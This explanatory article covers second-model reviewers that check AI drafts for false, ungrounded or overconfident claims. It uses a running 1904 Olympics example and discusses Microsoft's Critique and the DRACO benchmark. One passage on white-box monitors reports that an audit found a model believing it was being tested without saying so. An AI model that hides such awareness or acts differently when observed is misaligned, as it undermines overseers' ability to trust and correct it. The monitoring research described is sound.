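# Second-model reviewers that check AI answers for factual error and overconfidence before users see them

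## What is a second-model reviewer, and what should it catch?

A second-model reviewer is a language model that checks another language model's answer before or while it reaches the user. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently even without the facts, so their wrong answers tend to read much like right ones. Some commercial products therefore add a reviewer, as Microsoft does with its Critique feature. The reviewer looks for ordinary mistakes and overstated certainty. Harmful content and deliberate deception are separate problems with their own tools.

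Suppose a user asks which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics, and the model drafts the sentence "Chicago hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics." The draft sounds confident and plausible, but it is false. The International Olympic Committee awarded the Games to Chicago in 1901 but moved them to St. Louis before they opened, so a good deal of writing links the year with both cities. Before showing the draft to the user, the product passes it to a second model together with the question. If the second model flags the draft, the product can send it back for correction, withhold it or attach a warning. If not, the user sees the wrong answer and has no particular reason to doubt it.

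The primary model drafts the answer, and the reviewer, a separate model or a separate model call, checks the draft. A flag is the reviewer's verdict that an answer, or a claim within it, is wrong, unsupported or too confident. The reviewer can also be wrong. For example, a reviewer with only partial information about the award to Chicago could pass the false draft or flag a true one that names St. Louis.

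### Neighbouring arrangements

The arrangement most similar to a second-model reviewer is a model that rereads its own draft. Users prompt this themselves when they ask "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. In a survey by the technology-services company Telus Digital, reported in Digital Journal, 60% of adults who regularly use AI tools had asked a follow-up question of that sort, and only 14% said that the AI changed its response. Of those who saw a change, a quarter thought the new answer was more accurate, 40% thought it was about the same, 26% could not tell which answer was correct, and 8% thought the new one was less accurate. The survey recorded users' impressions and did not check the answers for accuracy. It still shows the method's limits for users, since a changed answer leaves them with two answers and no way to choose between them.

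A product can also use self-review, in which a fresh call to the same model presents the draft as a text to examine. In same-family review, the reviewer is a different model from the same family, and in cross-family review, it comes from a different family. All three include a separate checking step, which a user asking "Are you sure?" does not provide. The more the reviewer has in common with the primary model, the more likely it is to make the same factual errors.

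Models also grade other models' answers, usually in a benchmark or in a developer's tests before release. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, lists an "Equality Checker LLM" as the scorer for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard reasoning and knowledge questions. This kind of scorer compares the model's answer with a reference answer written in advance. A reviewer in a live product has no answer key, so it must use its own knowledge, a search or supplied documents to work out whether the answer is right. This is much harder, and a model that grades reliably with a key may review poorly without one.

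Many products also run a filter over their output to catch harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. The filter may well be a second model, and it may run at the same point in the pipeline as the reviewer. It would pass the Chicago draft every time, because it checks only for harm and the sentence is harmless.

### Unsupported, false and overconfident claims

What counts as an error depends on what the reviewer is meant to check. Groundedness means that the supplied documents support the answer, whether or not those documents are true. If a customer gives a chatbot a warranty document with a 24-month term and the chatbot writes 36 months in its draft, the draft is ungrounded, and the reviewer can establish this from the document alone.

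A claim is factually accurate if it is true of the world. The Chicago draft fails this test. There is no document to check the draft against, so the reviewer has to know the answer or find it.

An answer is overconfident when its wording or stated probability expresses more certainty than the model's past accuracy justifies. For example, a draft might say "Homer was born on Chios." Ancient writers disagreed about Homer's birthplace, and scholars still dispute whether a single poet of that name existed. A reviewer cannot show that the claim is false, but it can flag that the draft states it as fact and that "one ancient tradition places Homer's birth on Chios" would be defensible.

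An answer can easily pass one of these checks and fail the other. Suppose the user in the Olympic case had attached a 1902 newspaper article naming Chicago as the host of the coming Games. A reviewer that tests only for groundedness would pass "Chicago", which is false, because the article supports it. The same reviewer would flag "St. Louis", which is true, because nothing in the article supports it. So when a product maker reports that a reviewer catches most ungrounded claims, the buyer learns little about how many false ones get through, unless the documents are accurate and current.

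An answer can be correct and still overconfident. Suppose a model answers ten obscure questions, opens each answer with "certainly", and is right six times. A factual check should flag the four wrong answers. A confidence check has grounds to flag all ten, because being right six times in ten does not justify "certainly" on any of them. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether an answer is overconfident just from knowing whether it is true. It also needs the model's record over many answers, or some sign of how uncertain the model was about this one. The match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right is called calibration.

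### Misses and false alarms

A draft is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes. Researchers use different names for them, and the last column of the table lists the names that apply when "positive" means "accepted as correct".

| Draft | Reviewer | Outcome | Name where acceptance is "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Flags it | Caught error | True negative |
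| Wrong | Passes it | Miss | False positive |
| Right | Flags it | False alarm | False negative |
| Right | Passes it | Correct pass | True positive |

The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Neither rate can be worked out from the other. A reviewer that flags every answer has a miss rate of zero, but it is useless because it also flags every right answer.

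An invented example shows why both figures matter. A primary model drafts 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer flags 70 of the wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones, so its miss rate is 30% and its false alarm rate is 5%. Its verdict is correct for 925 of the 1,000 answers, only 25 more than if it never flagged anything. Of its 115 flags, 45 are mistaken, or 39%. If the primary model improves so that only 20 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, and the reviewer's two rates stay the same, the reviewer catches 14 errors, misses 6 and raises 49 false alarms. Now 78% of its flags are mistaken, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right answers to flag by mistake.

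Research papers use "false positive" in two opposite senses. Many papers on verification study models that pick correct solutions from a set of candidates, so they count accepting a correct answer as a positive result. A false positive in such a paper is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, and the false-positive rate is the miss rate. Work on error detection often counts a detected error as the positive instead, which makes the false-positive rate the false alarm rate. A reviewer with a 5% false-positive rate in the first sense lets only one in twenty wrong answers reach the user. In the second sense, it wrongly flags one in twenty correct answers, and the rate doesn't show how many wrong answers get through.

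A reviewer's miss rate also depends on whether misses are counted per answer or per claim. Suppose a long answer contains thirty claims, two of them false, and the reviewer flags one of the two. It has caught a bad answer but missed half of the false claims. The miss rate per answer will usually be lower than the miss rate per claim, because one catch is enough to count the whole answer as caught.

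### How often models guess

Reviewers would have much less to do if models declined to answer when they didn't know the fact. Artificial Analysis measures how far models fall short of this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across a broad range of topics, whose current version has 3,000 open-answer questions. The test scores accuracy and "hallucination rate" separately. The hallucination rate measures guessing as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined.

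This rate varies widely among the strongest models of late 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort (the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer), 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra also came second on the accuracy half of the same test, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can evidently have wide knowledge and still guess readily.

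A rate of 59% means that the model gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,800 of the 3,000 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, it answers 708 of the remaining 1,200 wrongly and declines the other 492, so about 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model with the same knowledge but a rate of 4% gives 48 wrong answers, which is under 3% of the answers it gives. A reviewer checking the first model would face almost fifteen times as many errors as one checking the second.

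These figures may not carry over to everyday use, because the questions are harder than what most people ask. They became harder in late October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that models had largely mastered, along with those in its public set. It also added new questions and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones. Because of these changes, comparing earlier rates with later ones reveals little about whether models are improving. The rate also records only whether a model answered, not how firmly it worded the answer, so it bears more directly on false claims than on overconfident ones.

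In the November results, GPT-6.2 Sol also scored 14 points below its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a question-and-answer test about software. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to answers that more often omit key facts. A reviewer that checks an answer claim by claim can miss such an omission, because every claim in the answer may be true, grounded and suitably worded.

### AI checking AI at work

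People at work have begun using one AI system to check another without waiting for products to do it for them. The usual explanation is that AI systems now produce more than people can check. Barry (2025), in *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, reports that the research firm Gartner holds this view. Gartner analyst Alicia Mullery said, "AI can make mistakes faster than we humans can catch them." Some organisations have responded by using AI models to check other AI models.

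By November 2026, UK business leaders were using one AI to fact-check another, according to a survey by the market-research company GWI. Woollacott (2026) describes the survey in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, an article for the trade publication ITPro. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of the leaders, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Just under four in ten reported internal rework as a result, 35% reported customer complaints and 26% reported financial losses. The 56% figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed. It also covers AI-based decisions in general, so it doesn't measure whether cross-checking helped.

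Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026), a June survey of more than 100 business users, found that 37% had put the same question to a different AI as a check in the previous 30 days, the most common method. Only 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data, and 15% had rerun the same prompt in the same AI. The percentages are rough, because the sample is small and Databox sells an analytics product that the survey's conclusions favour.

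A second-model reviewer examines a draft answer and returns a verdict on it. Asking a second AI the same question is cruder, because the user must compare the two answers and decide what a difference means. Databox dismisses this manual cross-checking with the phrase "A second guess is not a check", and it has some evidence for this. It showed respondents an AI-written business summary containing three real errors, along with the underlying data and a list of possible problems that mixed the real errors with three false ones. Only 5% found all three errors, 25% found none, and 28% flagged at least one problem that did not exist. Among the respondents who engaged with the test, those who habitually go back to the source data caught nearly three times as many errors as those who cross-check with another AI.

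That comparison cannot give a miss rate for the second model, because it scored what people spotted themselves, and those who return to source data may simply be more careful or better with numbers. It does show that human checkers often miss errors and raise false alarms, even with the data in front of them, so a reviewer that is far from perfect could still do better than the person who would otherwise do the checking.

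## How does a draft answer pass through review?

Suppose a user asks for a short account of the 1904 Olympics and attaches a 1902 newspaper article that names Chicago as the host. The primary model drafts three sentences: "The 1904 Summer Olympics took place in Chicago, alongside a world's fair. Thomas Hicks won the marathon in under three hours, after officials disqualified Fred Lorz for riding part of the way in a car. It was the strangest race in Olympic history." The draft contains two factual errors. The Games took place in St. Louis, and Hicks took almost three and a half hours. The world's fair, Hicks's win and Lorz's car ride are real.

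The simplest reviewer receives the question and the whole draft in one call and returns one verdict. A more thorough reviewer works in steps, which researchers call "decompose-then-verify". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual form, in which one model splits each sentence into small claims, a search component fetches evidence for each claim, and another model labels each claim as supported or not supported. A final step combines the labels into a judgment on the whole answer. Researchers developed this method to score answers after the fact, but a reviewer in a live product also has to act on the result.

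### Splitting the draft into claims

The first step takes the draft as input and returns a list of claims. For the Olympic draft, a good list would be:

1. The 1904 Summer Olympics took place in Chicago.
2. The 1904 Summer Olympics took place alongside a world's fair.
3. Thomas Hicks won the marathon at the 1904 Summer Olympics.
4. Thomas Hicks won the 1904 Olympic marathon in under three hours.
5. Officials disqualified Fred Lorz from the 1904 Olympic marathon for riding part of the way in a car.
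6. The 1904 Olympic marathon was the strangest race in Olympic history.

Splitting helps because the draft's first sentence is half true, so a single verdict would be wrong about one half. It also makes evidence easier to find. *SUCEA* (2025) gives the example of a claim about James VI's age when he took the Scottish throne. To check it, a system must identify James, find his biography and work out his age, and one search rarely returns all the passages it needs.

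Each claim also has to make sense on its own. The "It" that opens the draft's third sentence would be useless as a search term, so claim 6 names the race. The splitter also has to keep small words, because dropping "under" from claim 4 would produce a different false claim, and dropping a "not" would reverse a claim's meaning. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore has its splitter keep negations, quantities, dates and expressions of possibility. The paper deals with answers that a model writes from retrieved documents, but its splitter receives only the answer, because a model that also saw the documents might word the claims to fit them.

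Splitters still lose information. The list above dropped the word "after", which put the disqualification before Hicks's victory. That loss is harmless here, but *Claimify*, Microsoft's account of its claim-extraction method, gives more serious examples. In one, a text about Argentina's inflation reports a forecast of 300% and says other experts predict even higher rates. The extracted claims keep the 300% and omit the higher predictions. In another, the United Nations found that contaminated water had made residents ill, but the splitter produced the claim that the U.N. had found contaminated water in Derna, Libya. The U.N.'s finding was about the link between the water and the illness, not the water itself.

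If a claim is omitted before judging begins, the reviewer will miss any error in it, because no later step checks it. A distorted claim can cause a miss or a false alarm, because the reviewer is checking a statement that the primary model never made.

### Deciding which claims to check

The next step removes from the list any claims that no evidence could settle. Claims 1 to 5 stay. Claim 6 is an opinion, so a factual check should leave it alone, although a confidence check could still suggest the wording "one of the strangest races".

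A reviewer that skips this step will raise false alarms. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a system which treats everything as checkable may extract examples and hypothetical cases as assertions, then penalise the answer for them. The wording of the prompt that splits an answer into claims can also cause false alarms. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a splitting prompt from VeriScore instead of the one from FActScore, an earlier method designed for biographies. On general questions, the FActScore prompt often extracted claims that no outside source could verify.

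### Gathering evidence and judging each claim

For each remaining claim, the reviewer gathers a few passages of evidence. It then judges the claim against them and returns a label, often with a score or a written reason. The result depends heavily on where the evidence comes from.

When the reviewer has a supplied document to check against, it looks for places where the answer changes the document's data or adds to it, both of which Microsoft counts as ungrounded content. For a long document, the method in *Retromorphic Testing* splits the text into chunks, looks in each for support or conflict, and merges the results into one label per claim. It then runs a further check across the whole document.

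If Chicago is the only detail from the draft that appears in the 1902 article, the reviewer passes claim 1 and flags claims 2 to 5, three of which are true. It flags the false one, the marathon time, only because the article was published two years before the race. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* notes the same limit in a 2024 Microsoft feature, which brings an answer closer to its source documents without making it more accurate in any absolute sense.

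**A fresh web search** can correct an out-of-date document. In the pipeline of *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model searches Google, summarises the relevant facts, and writes a verdict with a justification. The pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* retrieves the top five pieces of evidence from Wikipedia for some of its work and uses Google Search for the rest. For claim 1, a search would easily find accounts of the St. Louis Games, but it would probably also find pages about the original award to Chicago, so the judging model has to distinguish the award from the event.

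Searching fails when the right page doesn't exist or doesn't rank highly, or when the page it finds repeats the primary model's error. Many pipelines also have only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", so a claim that the evidence contradicts gets the same label as a claim on which the search found nothing. If the product flags every "not supported" claim, it will raise false alarms about obscure but true claims whenever the search finds nothing.

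**The reviewer's own knowledge.** The reviewer can also check claims against what it learned in training. *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (2025) describes a method in which a model turns each factual claim into a precise question, which it can look up in an outside source or answer itself. For claim 4, the question might be "What was Thomas Hicks's winning time in the 1904 Olympic marathon?" A model that answers 3 hours and 28 minutes can then reject the claim.

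Checking a draft against what the reviewer learned in training needs no search, and it works well for facts that the reviewer learned correctly and the primary model got wrong. It doesn't work for private documents or for events after the reviewer's training. On obscure facts, the reviewer's verdict may be a guess, which can look the same as a verdict based on knowledge. A reviewer that learned the same falsehood as the primary model won't flag it.

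A second model can answer the user's question without reading the draft, so the draft's confident wording can't influence it. The reviewer then compares the two answers. Suppose the second answer places the Games in St. Louis, names Hicks as the marathon winner and doesn't mention Lorz or any finishing time. It conflicts with the draft on claim 1 and agrees with it on claim 3. The comparison doesn't test claims 4 and 5, because the second answer doesn't cover them.

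The conflict over claim 1 doesn't establish which city is right, so the reviewer still needs to check a search result or a document. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, since both may produce the same false claim. A related approach asks the primary model the same question several times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. *Shining a light on AI hallucinations*, in Communications of the ACM, describes one such method, called "semantic entropy".

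### Reading the primary model's activations

All of these methods work from text. A reviewer can also inspect the primary model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally as it reads and writes. Researchers call a monitor "white-box" if it inspects activations and "black-box" if it reads only the model's outputs and written reasoning.

People cannot read a model's raw activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method Anthropic developed to translate them into text. It uses two copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt activation close to the original, which encourages descriptions that preserve the activation's information.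 When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this in its output.

However, the training does not force the descriptions to be true. Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that they can contain false claims and vary with the network layer the tool reads. A monitor built on them can therefore make factual errors too.

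Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported for Anthropic's interpretability team on December 3 that the company already runs monitors based on such translation tools in production. Lindsey added that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still catch some problems that a text-only monitor would miss. The team expects this to matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps.

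These monitors are used to detect unwanted behaviour that the model doesn't put into words, so their use in production doesn't show that activations can reveal a wrong host city. In principle, they could help catch some factual errors. If the primary model's activations indicate uncertainty about Chicago but its draft gives Chicago without a caveat, a monitor could pass that signal to the reviewer. If the model has learned that Chicago hosted the Games, there may be no uncertainty to detect. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet normally lacks. Companies that run open models can use the method more easily, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions of their tool for several popular ones.

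Many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers don't understand their effectiveness and limits well, according to the *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Combining the verdicts

The next step combines the reviewer's verdicts on the five checkable claims into one result for the answer. The strictest rule flags the whole answer if any claim fails, and *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* uses this rule. It makes sense where one wrong dose or date can do damage, but it also makes false alarms more likely in long answers. If a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and these mistakes are independent, an answer with five correct claims has a 23% chance of a false alarm, and one with thirty has a 79% chance.

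Averaging has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a serious error. An answer with 29 true claims and one dangerous falsehood still scores 97%. A product that can edit or mark part of an answer can avoid both problems by acting on each claim's verdict separately.

Some designs instead combine different kinds of score. A patent examiner's response on the website IP Author quotes an earlier application by Aviyam, in which the system merges at least three relevance scores into one and compares the result with a preset threshold to decide whether the user gets the answer.

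### Setting the threshold

Judging models often return a score rather than a yes or no, so the product needs a threshold at which a claim is flagged. The table gives invented scores for the five claims, where a higher score means the reviewer rates the claim as more likely to be wrong.

| Claim | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games in Chicago | False | 0.95 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
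| Lorz rode in a car | True | 0.65 | Correct pass | False alarm | False alarm |
| Hicks under three hours | False | 0.55 | Miss | Caught | Caught |
| World's fair | True | 0.15 | Correct pass | Correct pass | False alarm |
| Hicks won | True | 0.05 | Correct pass | Correct pass | Correct pass |

At a threshold of 0.8, the reviewer catches one of the two false claims and flags none of the three true ones. At 0.5, it catches both false claims but also flags one true claim. At 0.1, it flags a second true claim.

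No threshold gets all five claims right, because the true story about Lorz sounds invented and has a higher score than the false finishing time, which sounds ordinary. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the reviewer needs better evidence, such as a search result that gives Hicks's time.

The best threshold for flagging a claim depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is wrong, *M* the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alarm, and assume that a correct flag does no harm. The expected harm is *p* × *M* if the reviewer passes the claim and (1 − *p*) × *F* if it flags the claim. Flagging does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). The threshold should be 0.5 if the two errors are equally harmful, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

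This calculation works only if the scores are calibrated. If only half of the claims that score 0.9 are wrong, a threshold that seems cautious will produce far more false alarms than the designers intended. They would have to test the scores on answers already known to be true or false, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

A product can also use two thresholds, blocking answers with high scores and adding a warning or running a slower check for those with moderate scores.

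### Acting on a flag

The last step turns the draft and its flags into the text the user will read. Suppose the reviewer has correctly flagged claims 1 and 4.

The product can **block** the answer, as in Aviyam's design. This keeps the two false claims from the user, but also the three true ones. If the flag is a false alarm, blocking withholds an entirely correct answer. Blocking is therefore easiest to justify where a wrong answer could do serious harm and the user can get help elsewhere.

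It can **regenerate** the answer by asking the primary model to try again, perhaps with the reviewer's objections attached. The same model may well repeat its mistake or make another, so the new draft also needs review. Repeating this until a draft passes can still leave users with many wrong answers. Suppose the primary model gets a hard question wrong in 80% of its drafts, and the reviewer has the 30% miss rate and 5% false alarm rate from the earlier example. Of every 100 drafts, 24 are wrong and pass, and 19 are right and pass. If each attempt is independent, about 56% of the answers that finally reach the user are wrong. That is better than 80%, but allowing more attempts won't lower it further, because each new wrong draft has the same 30% chance of passing.

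It can **rewrite** only the flagged words. This keeps the true claims, and changing "Chicago" to "St. Louis" is easy. The marathon time is harder to correct. If the flag marks "under three hours" as wrong and the rewriting model lacks the right time, it may invent a precise one, which would look more trustworthy than the original error. A false alarm can do even more damage, because it can put a false claim into a correct answer. If the primary model had correctly written "St. Louis", a reviewer relying on the 1902 article would have flagged it, and the rewriting model would have replaced it with "Chicago".

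The Daily Upside's *Microsoft wants to solve inaccuracy hallucination in AI models* raises the general concern that models that correct hallucinations may also hallucinate and do more harm than good. This is reasonable, but it is an opinion, not a measured rate.

It can **add a hedge or a label**. This suits the opinion in claim 6 and claims that the evidence doesn't settle. It is a poor remedy for a claim the reviewer has good reason to think is false. "The Games may have taken place in Chicago" is more cautious than the draft, but it still points the user to the wrong city. A label on the whole answer also doesn't help the user find the faulty claim, and hedges on true claims make them sound doubtful.

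Finally, it can **pass the answer to a person**. AISI lists human review alongside automated safeguards as a response that monitoring can trigger. A person can telephone someone, consult a paper archive or ask the user what they meant. But people are slow, and they also miss errors, as Databox's test showed. They will probably miss more if the reviewer sends them many false alarms, since people who keep finding nothing wrong have less reason to look closely.

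### Microsoft's three-model design

A recent Microsoft patent application combines several of these steps. The company filed *Identification and Rectification of Hallucinations in AI-Generated Content* in May 2025, and the US patent office published it on November 19, 2026. Nebula's *Microsoft patents AI system that spots and fixes made-up facts in text* reproduces its abstract and first claim, which set out a system with three models:

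- The first language model receives the user's query and some associated context, such as the dataset from which it should draw its answer. It produces an answer made up of passages.
- The "hallucination identifier" is a second, different language model. It receives the answer, the query and the context, and looks for passages that may contain a hallucination. It gives such a passage a tag with a category and a score, and outputs its internal reasoning along with the tagged passage.
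- The "rectifier" receives that output. It builds a prompt from the passage, the tag, the query and the context, uses the prompt to produce a corrected answer, and sends this to the user.

The identifier's tag marks the suspect words and gives the type and likelihood of the suspected fault, so the rectifier can leave the rest of the answer alone. In the first claim, the likelihood score goes into the rectifier's prompt rather than being compared with a threshold to block the answer, and the rectifier determines how much weight to give it.

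The identifier and the rectifier both work from the supplied context, so the design mainly tests and restores groundedness. If the context were an accurate history of the Games, the identifier could tag "Chicago" and "under three hours", and the rectifier would have the facts to correct them. With only the 1902 article as context, the identifier would probably leave "Chicago" untagged, and the rectifier could alter or remove the true sentence about Lorz. The first claim requires the identifier to be a different model from the first, but the two can belong to the same model family.

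According to the abstract, developers can also use the tags before release to decide whether to deploy a model or accept a change to its software, to identify models that need further work because they hallucinate badly, and to compare ways of writing prompts.

Two other Microsoft applications handle the rewriting differently. In *EP 4736060 A1* (Potash, 2026), a rewriting model takes the generated text and the content of a webpage, and the user receives the rewritten version. An older application from April 2023, summarised in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Microsoft filed patent application on method for eliminating artificial intelligence hallucinations* (2024), describes a system that scores an answer against outside knowledge, revises it if the score is poor, and then scores the revision. The first claim of the newer application doesn't include this second check, and the corrected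 answer goes straight from the rectifier to the user. The claim's wording does not rule out a second check, but a product that followed only the steps in the claim could not catch an error introduced by the rectifier.

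## Which products review answers this way?

Few makers of AI products say that a second model checks their answers. The table lists five products whose makers describe some kind of check, but only Critique and the DoorDash assistant clearly have a language model review a draft before the user reads it. More products probably do this, since companies may run checks without announcing them. Patent applications are a poor guide to which products do, because a company can patent a design without ever selling it.

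| Product | Reviewer | When it checks | What starts it | Results in the maker's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Critique | Claude, on a GPT draft | Before delivery | A menu choice | Benchmark scores |
| DoorDash's support assistant | A similarity test, then a language model | Before delivery | Automatic | A percentage fall in hallucinations |
| Amazon's Health AI | "Auditor agents" | "In real time" | Automatic | None |
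| Google Gemini's double-check | Google Search | After delivery | A button | None |
| Arena's Fact Checker | Several models | After delivery | A button | None |

### Critique in Microsoft's Researcher

Researcher is part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for work. It answers a user's question by searching the web and the user's work files, then writing a long report with citations. Microsoft added Critique to Researcher on March 30, 2026. Critique splits the work between two models, as Anand (2026) explains in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*. One model plans the research, runs the searches and writes a draft. The other reviews the draft and produces the improved report that the user sees. According to Microsoft's help page, GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it, so this is cross-family review. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher Agent Now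 Uses GPT and Claude* quotes Microsoft as expecting the workflow to become "bidirectional", which would presumably let GPT review Claude's drafts too.

The reviewer checks a report's sources, completeness and grounding. It gives preference to reputable sources that suit the subject and that readers can verify. A complete report does everything the user requested. Grounding is the strictest standard, because every key claim needs a precise citation to a reliable source.

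This review mostly checks whether sources support the report's claims, so a false claim would pass if it precisely cited a reputable source that was mistaken. The source reliability criterion offers some protection because it should steer the report away from sources that are often wrong. No criterion specifically covers overconfidence, though a firm claim with thin evidence could fail the grounding standard.

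Microsoft's patent application describes separate models for tagging suspect passages and for rewriting. In Critique, Claude does both. Anand says the review should strengthen the report without making the reviewer "a second author". That limit matters because Anand describes no later check for errors introduced in the rewriting.

Steve Gustavson, Microsoft's corporate vice president for design and research, told GeekWire why the company uses two models: "When one model does both, you get the same blind spots twice." This is a reasonable prediction, but Microsoft hasn't published the comparison needed to confirm it, between review by Claude and review by GPT.

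### The DRACO test

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports. Staff at the AI search company Perplexity and their collaborators built it from a sample of 1,000 difficult requests that users had made to Perplexity's research tool (*DRACO*, 2026). They removed personal details, made the requests more specific, and narrowed them to 100 tasks in ten fields, including medicine, law and finance.

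Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task with help from a language model. Each guide has about 39 weighted criteria. A judging model checks the report against each criterion. Most criteria earn points, but some deduct points for faults such as dangerous medical advice. The score is the points earned minus any penalties, as a percentage of the points available.

Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge and averaged five runs per task. It followed the benchmark paper's protocol, in which the judge grades the same report five times. The runs therefore measure how consistent the judge is, not how much a system's reports would vary if it researched the same question five times.

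Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the benchmark paper. The standard error was 1.90 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the lead is roughly 3 to 11 points. Anand also expresses the lead as 13.88% of Perplexity's score, which was 50.4% with GPT-5.2 as judge, so Researcher scored about 57.4%. Petri quotes Microsoft's claim that Researcher "now scores 13.8% higher", which a reader could easily mistake for 13.8 points.

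Microsoft's comparison with single-model Researcher shows the effect of the review more clearly than the comparison with Perplexity, which differs in many other ways, including how it searches. Adding Critique raised scores by 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Citation quality also improved. All four gains were statistically significant, as were the gains in eight of the ten fields. The exceptions were academic questions and "Needle in a Haystack" tasks, which ask for information that is hard to locate.

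These gains suggest that the review accounts for less than half of the 7.0-point lead. The benchmark paper scores each of the four areas from 0 to 100. If Microsoft used the same scale, adding Critique can't have raised the overall score by much more than 3 points, so Researcher would have beaten Perplexity by around 4 points without a second model.

### What the DRACO result leaves open

Microsoft compared a report produced in one pass with a report produced in two. Critique might have done better because Claude found problems GPT had missed, or because a second pass gives any model another chance to fill gaps and tidy the text. To separate these explanations, Microsoft would have to test a version in which GPT reviews its own draft under the same instructions. The choice of Claude would hardly matter if that version gained 2.5 points on factual accuracy, but if it gained nothing, Gustavson's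 remark about blind spots would have strong support.

The factual accuracy score is also a poor measure of how many errors the reviewer caught. DRACO has an average of 20.5 factual criteria per task, and on average only 0.4 of them deduct points. The rest award points for correct facts that the experts expected to see. For example, a DRACO task about the 1904 Olympics might have a criterion that the report names St. Louis as the host. A report that names Chicago and a report that never mentions the host would both get no points for that criterion. If no criterion covers Thomas Hicks's marathon time, getting it wrong doesn't lower the score.

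A reviewer could therefore raise the score by adding correct facts while leaving every false claim in place, or remove several false claims without raising it. Anand attributes the gain in factual accuracy to Critique "challenging weak claims" and enforcing precision. That may be right, but better coverage could have produced the same gain. Microsoft has not published how many false claims GPT's drafts contained and how many survived Claude's review, which are the figures needed to calculate a miss rate.

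Another problem is that OpenAI makes both the judge, GPT-5.2, and the model that writes Researcher's drafts. A judge may give higher scores to writing that resembles the output of its own developer's models. Any such bias would matter most in the comparison with Perplexity, whose best system runs on Claude. Its effect on the comparison with single-model Researcher is harder to predict, since Claude revises the text that Critique delivers. Microsoft chose GPT-5.2 because it was the strictest of the three judges in the benchmark paper, but a strict judge can lower every system's scores and still be biased.

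The choice of judge can also change the gap between two systems. In the benchmark paper, three judges graded the same reports from Perplexity's tool, and all three scored it higher with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Claude Opus 4.5. The difference was 3.3 points with Google's Gemini-3-Pro as judge, 5.2 with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and 7.1 with GPT-5.2. Microsoft's 7.0-point lead might also be much smaller or larger under another judge.

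DRACO's design may have made Perplexity easier to beat. Its builders found difficult requests partly by looking for users who had disliked Perplexity's answers. They also sent back for revision any scoring guide that gave Perplexity's tool more than 90%, which happened for about 45% of tasks. Both steps are good ways to make a benchmark hard, but they select for questions and criteria on which Perplexity does badly, which disadvantages it more than its competitors.

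The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* points out that Microsoft also didn't compare Researcher with OpenAI's newer, GPT-5-based Deep Research. The benchmark paper had tested older OpenAI versions, the best of which scored 31.7% with GPT-5.2 as judge. By June 2026, a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev listed several newer Claude models with DRACO scores of 77% or more, but Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, so those scores can't be compared with Microsoft's. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 80.4% with that judge and 58.8% with a version of Gemini as judge.

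### Who can use Critique

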